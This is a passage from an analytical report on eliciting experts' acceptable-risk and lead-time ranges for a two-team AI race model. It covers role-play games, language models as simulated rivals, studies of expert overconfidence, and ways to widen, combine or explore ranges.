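If a follower's acceptable risk rises in proportion to the gap, a longer lead doesn't make the race safer, because the extra risk the follower accepts offsets the extra time. If acceptable risk falls as the gap grows, perhaps because a distant follower gives up on winning, a longer lead helps more than the usual formula implies. This is another reason to ask for acceptable risk at more than one gap. Specialists who can't give a number may still be able to say whether acceptable risk would rise or fall with the gap.

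### Language models play more extreme policies

If people are hard to recruit, an analyst might have language models play the rival. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested this with the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

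GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found 11 common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. GPT-5-nano followed one of just three patterns, all mostly safe, in 95% of its races. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap, whereas people's choices barely changed.

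The models also played as their instructions suggested. The researchers gave some of them a description of the company's executive, with six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, the correlation between the chosen gamble and Unsafe play was practically zero (−0.015). If an analyst told a model to play "a government that tolerates risk", its answers would mostly reflect that description, so they would be weak evidence of how a real government would act.

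It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Its choices also depended on arbitrary labels, since changing the story around the game affected them when the letter P stood for Safe but not when Q did. The larger models may do better, but the study did not give them the same test.

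### Intelligence Rising

A role-playing game can include things that a short experiment leaves out, such as treaties, spying and elections. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. They compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Three facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

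A colleague who had not run any of the games then asked the facilitators what they had learned. Each facilitator answered three broad questions alone, and then the three of them sorted the answers into themes together. Working alone first and then as a group resembles a Delphi study, but the facilitators gave no probabilities or ranges.

In these games, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, often with a cyber operation. The two-team model doesn't include attacks on a rival. A government might refuse a 30% risk of an AI disaster and still risk a war to stop its rival, so elicitors should ask about sabotage and attack separately from the risk of an AI disaster.

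Taken at face value, the games suggest that acceptable risk is very high, but players lose nothing if their imaginary world ends, and the rules give each team conditions for victory. On the other hand, the players took these risks even though their backgrounds should have made them more careful than real officials. Many worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences.

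The facilitators' roles are another source of bias. They helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They also swapped lessons between games, so their three opinions are not independent. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

With little extra work, future games could measure how much risk players accept. Before a team deployed its AI, the facilitator would tell the players the chance of disaster and record whether they went ahead. If a team deployed at a stated risk of 30%, the highest risk it would accept in the game is at least 30%. Varying the stated risk and the size of the rival's lead across games would test whether players accept more risk when they are behind.

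### Officials, specialists and public statements

Officials know the most about how their government decides, but they may answer strategically. A follower's officials gain by seeming cautious when the leader is choosing its precautions, and by seeming reckless when the leader is deciding how much to offer for a truce. Secrecy also usually prevents people who have seen the plans from discussing them.

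Specialists outside the government can speak freely, but they may assume that the rival thinks as they do. Players of Intelligence Rising, who were mostly American and European, were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments and companies. They generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the US. They may be right, or they may care about AI safety themselves and have attributed their own priorities to a government they know less well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even US citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

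One check is to ask each specialist how much risk each government would accept, and to explain any difference. If nearly all of them give both governments the same figure, they may be reporting their own tolerance for risk. The panel should also include people who have worked inside the rival's political system.

Public statements are easy to collect but hard to turn into numbers. A leader who promises never to come second, or to put safety first, hasn't said how much risk they would accept. Such leaders are also speaking to voters, investors and rivals. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams often behaved badly in private while publicly criticising others for the same thing, and companies stressed safety to governments but neglected it in their own work. A game can't prove that real leaders do this, but these results are a good reason to give more weight to actions that involve a sacrifice,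 such as delaying a profitable product, than to speeches.

### Does winning settle everything?

Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk is about whether the first to build very advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else. If it would, the loser of the race could lose its independence. Otherwise, the loser would face a stronger competitor for some years and could still catch up.

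AI could give one side a decisive advantage by speeding up AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in capability. The leader might then break into its rivals' networks and disable their defences before they could respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such AI is likely to give its owner a decisive advantage, or at least to appear to. Some of their games ended early because one side had gained a decisive advantage through cyber power alone.

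But rivals can steal a leader's work, and theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. More than one team often built the most advanced AI in the same final turn, though a turn represents about two years, so one team could still have been many months ahead. Players also tended to reject the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators think the players may have been realistic about markets or may have failed to imagine extreme outcomes. There is also some historical support for the doubters, since the US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union stayed independent and built its own.

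The two beliefs lead to quite different ranges. The table sets L/t at 0.2 and d at 1, which puts a rival's total victory halfway between a safe win and a disaster. The values of e for the first belief match those Roussel and colleagues used for W, and those for the second run from below to above Currie's estimate of 0.2 to 0.3.

| What the government believes | Value of winning, e | Acceptable risk, r | Chance of disaster |
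|---|---|---|---|
| Winning brings a decisive advantage | 0.7 to 1 | 35% to 50% | 43% to 60% |
| Winning brings a temporary advantage | 0.1 to 0.4 | 5% to 20% | 0% |

A government that thought defeat was as bad as a disaster would have an acceptable risk of 100%, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The ranges in the table don't overlap, so an elicitor who asks for a single range will probably get either one of them or a wide one that also covers the gap between them. It would be better to ask experts first how likely the rival's leaders are to believe that winning is decisive, and then how much risk those leaders would accept if they do and if they don't. The experts don't need to settle whether winning is in fact decisive.

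This dispute also affects what a treaty could achieve. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who live in the UK and the US, came to find a Chinese victory more acceptable, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. If such a guarantee lowered the value a follower places on winning from 0.9 to 0.4, with d at 1 and L/t at 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall from 56% to zero. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop the winner from breaking its promise. If the follower thought the guarantee had only an even chance of holding, its value of winning would be 0.65 and the chance of disaster would be 38%. A panel should therefore estimate how far each government would trust such a promise, as well as how much it fears defeat.

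## Whether elicited ranges are too narrow

An elicited range is useful only if the true value usually falls inside it. Researchers have compared thousands of experts' ranges with true values found later, and most individual experts' ranges were too narrow. This matters more for a race model than for a single forecast, because its results depend on several ranges being right at once.

### What the hit rates show

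*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which 79 specialists in health and ecology predicted rates of infectious disease or the numbers of marine invertebrates. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which the researchers regard as a substantial improvement on earlier work. In a 1992 study by Russo and Schoemaker, cited in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* (Lin and Wang, 2009), a group of managers gave 90% ranges for questions about their own field, and the ranges contained the true answer 40% to 60% of the time.

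*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* comes closest to the situation of a race modeller, who also needs about four ranges from each expert. In it, 93 experts each gave a 75% range for four quantities. On average, 1.82 of an expert's four ranges contained the true value, compared with the three expected from well-calibrated experts.

| Who gave the ranges | Confidence claimed | Hit rate |
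|---|---|---|
| Health specialists and ecologists | 80% | 68% |
| Managers, on their own field | 90% | 40–60% |
| Experts on COVID-19 | 75% | 46% |
| Members of the public on COVID-19 | 75% | 12% |

All four COVID-19 questions were about one pandemic, so a single surprise could have spoiled several answers.

The largest body of evidence comes from the seed questions in Cooke's collection of studies. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 of these 90% ranges and found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions. Lin and Wang later measured the width of the ranges, rather than how often they contained the truth, by comparing the truth's distance from the middle of each range with the distance expected if the range were accurate. Across 27 panels and 203 experts, the average range was 54% as wide as it needed to be. If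 an expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 90% range that narrow contains the truth about 63% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found ranges that were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

In Lin and Wang's data, the worst panel gave ranges only 15% as wide as they needed to be, while a panel on composite materials gave ranges that were slightly too wide. Lin and Wang point out that weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, tend to be better calibrated than experts in other fields. Experts on AI leads get similar feedback every few months, but experts on the risk a government would accept get almost none, so ranges for that risk are probably less trustworthy.

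Most of the AI elicitations in the earlier sections can't be checked this way yet. Nobody knows the true values for SaferAI's questions about future cybercriminals or the workshop's question about a government-led AI project. Some questions in the forecasting tournament, where participants gave probabilities, now have answers, and both groups of participants underestimated AI progress.

### Why panels do better than their members

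Cooke's calibration test is stricter than a count of hits. Only 140 of 530 experts (26%) in 49 studies passed it at the usual 5% level, according to *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022). Even a pass is fairly weak evidence of good calibration, because the test assumes that the expert is accurate, and ten or so seed questions often can't show otherwise. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* proposes an equivalence test, which instead assumes that the expert is not well calibrated unless the answers show otherwise.

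Yet when analysts averaged the same experts' probability distributions, the result failed the test in only two of the 49 studies with equal weights and in three with performance weights. When they instead averaged the experts' low figures and high figures separately, a method earlier tests had already shown to be risky, the result failed in 28.

Cooke shows that the methods differ so much because the width of an averaged distribution reflects both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement, while averaging the ends of their ranges leaves out the disagreement. Suppose one expert expects an AI lead of 2 months and another expects 12, each with a standard deviation of one month. The averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 5.1 months. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives a standard deviation of one month, however far apart the experts' estimates are.

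Disagreement among experts makes up for much of their individual overconfidence, but only if they make different mistakes. A panel of foreign specialists who have read the same books may agree closely on how much risk the rival would accept and all be wrong.

Asking for ranges also improves the best guess, even when the ranges are too narrow. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared the average of the experts' best guesses with the middle of their pooled distributions. The average of best guesses typically had errors about 1.46 times as large. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' best guesses averaged 533, and the middle of their pooled distribution was close to 200.

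Lin and Wang doubt that seed questions can identify the better experts. In their analysis, the variance was 0.236 between experts, 0.340 between questions, and 1.272 from chance and everything else. But the last figure applies to a single answer. Averaging over ten seed questions reduces it to about 0.13, roughly half the variance between experts, so real differences would usually still show. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, and the shuffled panels almost never had differences between experts as large as those in the real panels.

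### How the question changes the range

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared questions that fix the confidence level in advance, as Cooke's do, with the four-question format that SaferAI used. The four-question format produced less overconfidence, a moderate effect of 0.61 standard deviations. The uncertainty range around that estimate is 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

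A bigger change is to stop asking for limits. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make repeated choices in a computerised tool, which builds a range from the values their choices have not ruled out. Across four experiments, this produced much less overconfidence than eight methods that asked for values directly, and more accurate best guesses. For an AI race, the tool could ask whether a lead is probably closer to three months or nine, then offer further choices.

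Other researchers change the confidence level. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of health spending, used 80% ranges because these typically show less overconfidence. Discussion may also help. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks to ecosystem services in New Zealand bays*, experts widened their ranges after a workshop. The study interprets this as less overconfidence, though a wider range is an improvement only if the first one was too narrow. In the workshop on the US government's role in AI, the average range hardly changed.

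Paying experts for a high hit rate would not work by itself, because an expert could score exactly 90% by making nine ranges absurdly wide and one absurdly narrow. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an online post, argues that narrow ranges can be reasonable because people normally try to give informative answers. One commenter replied that the behaviour would still be irrational in people who understood what a 90% range was and were paid to be calibrated. The dispute makes little practical difference to a modeller, because a range that gives up accuracy to be informative is still too narrow for the model. But the post's explanation suggests telling experts plainly that a wide range is an acceptable answer.

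### Four ranges at once

The two-team model has four inputs if the modeller splits acceptable risk into e and d. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the misses are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To raise that to 90%, each range needs about a 97.4% chance of containing the true value. For a bell curve, that means a range 1.7 times as wide as an 80% range. If the experts' 80% ranges really contain the true value only 68% of the time, they need to be 2.2 times as wide.

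Correlation between the misses changes these figures, as the table shows.

| Hit rate of each range | All four hold, misses independent | All four hold, misses always coincide | All four hold, misses never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% | 20% |
| 68% | 21% | 68% | 0% |
| 46% | 4% | 46% | 0% |

If the four quantities follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 41% rises only to 49%. A correlation of 0.9 brings it to 67%. Cooke and colleagues cite research on the older studies in the collection, which found that very few experts made errors that were strongly correlated from one question to the next. In the COVID-19 study, the number of hits varied slightly more from expert to expert than it would if misses were independent (a standard deviation of 1.17 instead of about 1), which suggests some clustering.

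The inputs to a race model could be more closely linked than most seed questions. If AI starts to automate AI research sooner than a panel expects, its ranges for the lead, the price of safety and the value of winning could all be wrong together. Because misses would coincide more often, all four ranges would be more likely to be right, but a failure would tend to affect several inputs at once.

### The model with wide and narrow ranges

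The chance of disaster in the two-team model is

1 − L(1 + d)/(t·e)

or zero if that is negative. The table gives two sets of ranges with the same middle values, which are those of the first worked case. The narrow ranges are half as wide as the others, which is close to the average shortfall that Lin and Wang found.

| Input | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, L | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
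| Value of winning, e | 0.6 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Price of safety, t | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Badness of disaster, d | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| **Chance of disaster** | **0 to 92%** | **31 to 81%** |

With the wide ranges, the risk is highest when the lead is smallest, safety slows development the most, and the follower cares most about winning and least about disaster. The risk is then 1 − 0.1/1.2, or 92%. With the opposite values, the lead is more than enough for complete safety, so the risk is zero.

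Suppose a government will seek a treaty if the risk of racing exceeds 25%. With the narrow ranges, every combination of inputs gives a risk above 25%, but with the wide ranges, some combinations give a risk of 25% or less. An analyst whose experts were overconfident by the usual amount would therefore tell the government that the risk had been shown to exceed its threshold when the evidence did not establish this.

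Taking the extremes of every input at once can also exaggerate the uncertainty, because all four are unlikely to be at their worst or best together. Suppose the wide ranges are accurate 80% ranges for four independent bell curves. The 0–92% range then contains the true risk about 97% of the time, since a miss on one input often leaves the result within bounds. Even the 31–81% range contains it about 74% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 41% chance that every input is within its range.

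Halving the widths of the ranges has little effect on a statement about the typical result, but it can make an unusual result look more than ten times rarer than it is. On the same assumptions, the risk has about an 8% chance of being below 25%, but an analyst who mistook the narrow ranges for accurate 80% ranges would put that chance well below 1%.

### Widening every range by a rule

Since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, an analyst could multiply every width by a fixed factor. Lin and Wang's average of 54% implies a factor of about 1.85. The rule takes little effort to apply, is easy to inspect, and uses the best available record of how experts have done. Doubling the narrow ranges above would recover the wide ones and avoid the false claim about 25%.

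Panels vary widely around the average, so widening every range by a factor of 1.85 would still leave the worst panel in Lin and Wang's data with about 28% of the width it needed. It would also make the best-calibrated panels' ranges almost twice as wide as they should be. Experts who know about the rule can narrow their answers in advance, and those trained to avoid overconfidence may already have widened theirs. A commenter on the statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) argues that no mathematical correction will work consistently because the problem is psychological, though changing how people think about the question might help a lot.

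Widening ranges by a rule also differs from SaferAI's rescaling, which converts a range to another confidence level but assumes the expert's stated confidence is accurate. Widening makes most sense in a second run of the model, reported next to the original, with the widening factor based on the panel's answers to seed questions if there are any.

### Keeping every expert's extremes

Another response is to run the model from the lowest value any expert gave to the highest. If one expert puts the lead at 1 to 3 months and another at 10 to 14, the model covers 1 to 14 months. The analyst doesn't have to decide who is right, and the range still includes minority views. If a disaster would be irreversible, one specialist's warning may matter more than the panel's typical opinion. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* tested several ways of combining ranges and found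 that all of them reduced miscalibration.

The combined range depends on who is on the panel, though. Adding an expert can widen it but never narrow it, so a panel of 50 will look more uncertain than an equally knowledgeable panel of five. A single eccentric can set its upper or lower limit. The range also has no stated confidence level, and if all the experts share an assumption, their extremes depend on it too. In the combining study, the best-performing method used the experts' quartiles, which ignore the most extreme answers. For a race model, it seems better to keep the extremes, along with the reasons for them, and drop a value only when the expert who gave it withdraws it.

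### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers where analysts usually give one. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and the difference between the two numbers represents ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. Somebody who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides, but that would hide how much is unknown.

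The method can reveal agreement that probabilities hide. In one study, a group of sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of human extinction from AI, and a concerned group gave 25%. Lohn calculates that both groups could hold the same belief of 0.05% if the sceptics had strong evidence against extinction and the concerned group had almost none. However, the reasons the two groups gave suggest that their beliefs differed as well.

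For a race model, analysts could calculate belief and plausibility directly from the experts' ranges. If L/t is 0.2, the risk exceeds 25% when the rival's acceptable risk is above about 27%. Suppose that, of ten experts, four give ranges entirely above 27%, one gives a range entirely below it, and five give ranges that include it. Belief that the risk exceeds 25% is then 40%, and plausibility is 90%. From these two numbers, an official can see that little evidence contradicts the claim and that much of the panel is unsure.

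Overconfidence can also narrow the gap between belief and plausibility. If the experts gave ranges half as wide, perhaps only two ranges would still include 27%. With six ranges entirely above 27% and two entirely below, belief would be 60% and plausibility 80%, without any new evidence.

Combining experts' judgements by this method is also awkward. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief ranges from 3% to 32%, and the plausibility from 4% to 100%, depending on which of two combination rules the analyst uses and on whether the rest of each expert's judgement is ignorance or confidence that there will be no catastrophe. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. For a race panel, the most useful part of the idea is probably counting the ranges on each side of a threshold,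 which avoids the combination rules.

### Settling concepts before numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project holds that experts should first agree on what they are estimating. It aims to understand the debates rather than elicit a correct answer to a question that rests on disputed assumptions. This is a strong point about race models, since experts can mean very different things by "lead". Asking each expert what would have to happen for the true value to fall outside their range may also expose an assumption they hadn't noticed.

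But clear concepts don't make people well calibrated. The specialists whom Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested knew what a rate of infection was, and their ranges still missed the true value too often. The project had not found a way to summarise its discussions briefly, and governments will make decisions about AI before the experts have finished defining their terms. It is best to clarify the concepts on the first day of an elicitation and then ask for the ranges.

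### Using ranges only to explore

Steven Bankes of RAND promoted using models to explore instead of predict, and his colleague Robert Lempert helped turn this into robust decision making. The analyst starts with the possible policies, runs each through many combinations of inputs, and looks for the combinations in which it fails. The experts' ranges then only set how far to search. The experts don't need to say how likely each value is, which they do badly.

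The two-team model is small enough to show this by hand. Each of the four wide ranges has two ends, which gives 16 combinations. Suppose a policy succeeds if the chance of disaster is 50% or less.

| Policy | Combinations in which it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 of 16 |
| Lengthen the lead by 0.1 (three months in the worked case) | 10 of 16 |
| Offer the loser a guarantee that lowers e by 0.3 | 9 of 16 |
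| Do both | 12 of 16 |

In all four combinations where both policies together still fail, the rival began with e at 1, so it considered its opponent's victory as bad as a disaster scored at zero. The planner can therefore investigate the rival's starting e next, and may need a stronger guarantee. Success in 12 of the 16 combinations doesn't mean a 75% chance of success, because the combinations aren't equally likely.

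The number of combinations grows very quickly as inputs are added. Convergence Analysis, a group that uses scenarios to study AI strategy, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 features of the future that could combine in more than 15 million ways. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these combinations to four scenarios, so the scenarios are only as good as the forecasts. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had 486 combinations and examined its variables mostly one at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when several variables change together.

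Convergence Analysis also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Experts still have to judge which scenarios are more likely, but by that point the question is much more specific.

Narrow ranges are a problem for exploration too. With the narrow set, the two policies together succeed in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the highest risk is 53%. With the wide set, the highest risk is 76%. A planner who explored only the narrow ranges would see little cause for concern. If the model takes little compute to run, it is worth searching well beyond the experts' limits and then asking them about the failures found there.

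### Asking which side of a line

An expert may be unsure whether the lead is four months or nine but quite sure that it is less than a year. When a decision depends only on whether the lead is less than a year, the analyst doesn't need to know the width of the expert's range or the shape of the distribution inside it.

The table gives the value of each input at which the risk no longer exceeds 25%, with the other three inputs held at their middle values.

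| Input | Middle value | Wide range | Value at which risk falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, L | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Value of winning, e | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Price of safety, t | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Badness of disaster, d | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 |

None of these values is inside its wide range, so an expert asked about each input separately would answer no four times. The full run with wide ranges still includes a risk of zero. Moving any two inputs to their favourable ends leaves the risk at 25% or higher, but moving any three takes it below 25%. An analyst relying on the four separate answers might wrongly conclude that the risk is certainly above 25%.

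The analyst therefore needs to ask about the combination. In the two-team model, the risk is 25% or less when L/t is at least three quarters of the rival's acceptable risk. An elicitor could ask, "If the leader spent its whole lead on safety, would the chance of disaster fall by at least three quarters of the risk its rival would accept?" Few experts could answer this alone, but specialists on safety and on the rival government could answer it together.

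Questions of this kind have their own biases. Mentioning a lead of a year may pull an expert's estimate towards a year, and experts who know what the government will do with the answer may give the one that leads to the policy they prefer. To counter this, elicitors could show different experts different thresholds, including some that don't affect the decision. The method also needs somebody to say where the threshold is, which Qian's conversations in Washington suggest may be hard.

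### When a wide range seems to say nothing

If a modeller reports only that the chance of disaster is between 0 and 92%, critics will fairly object that anybody could have guessed as much. Officials may then ignore the model or choose the end of the range that suits them. A range that wide can't support a rule with a 25% threshold or justify a delay of a particular number of months.

But the width reflects the state of the evidence. If careful experts' ranges lead to 0–92%, anyone who claims to know from this model that the risk is 60% has added an assumption, and the analyst can ask what it was. The run also shows what would be worth finding out. If L/t were known to be 0.2, the risk would be between 33% and 80% across the range for the rival's acceptable risk. If acceptable risk were known to be 0.53, the risk would be between 30% and 84%. Either result would establish that the risk exceeds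 25%. Other values might not, since with an acceptable risk of 0.3 the risk could still be anywhere from 0 to 72%.

Some conclusions also hold across the whole range. In this model, a longer lead never increases the risk, and it reduces the risk in every combination where it isn't already zero. A government that believes the model could act on that without knowing how large the risk is. But if, for example, the follower accepts more risk as it falls further behind, a longer lead may achieve nothing.

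### What no range can cover

Every range in these calculations is for an input to the two-team formula, and the formula itself may be wrong. For example, it assumes the safest equilibrium. With the most reckless one, in which the risk is 1 − L/t, the same wide ranges would give a risk of 62.5% to 92% instead of 0 to 92%. Even a perfectly calibrated panel could not have expressed this difference in its answers, which cover only the inputs.

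Analysts can run the models they know about side by side, as seismic hazard studies do with a logic tree. The weights on the branches are also judgements, and may be as overconfident as any other. The tree has no branch for the possibility that nobody has thought of the right model. Some faults show up only when the model's predictions are compared with what happens, for instance if a lab does less safety work as its lead grows when the model predicted more. An elicitor can look for other faults by showing the panel the model before asking for any ranges, and asking each expert to describe a race that it couldn't represent, such as one in which the follower sabotages the leader or the losing team causes a disaster.
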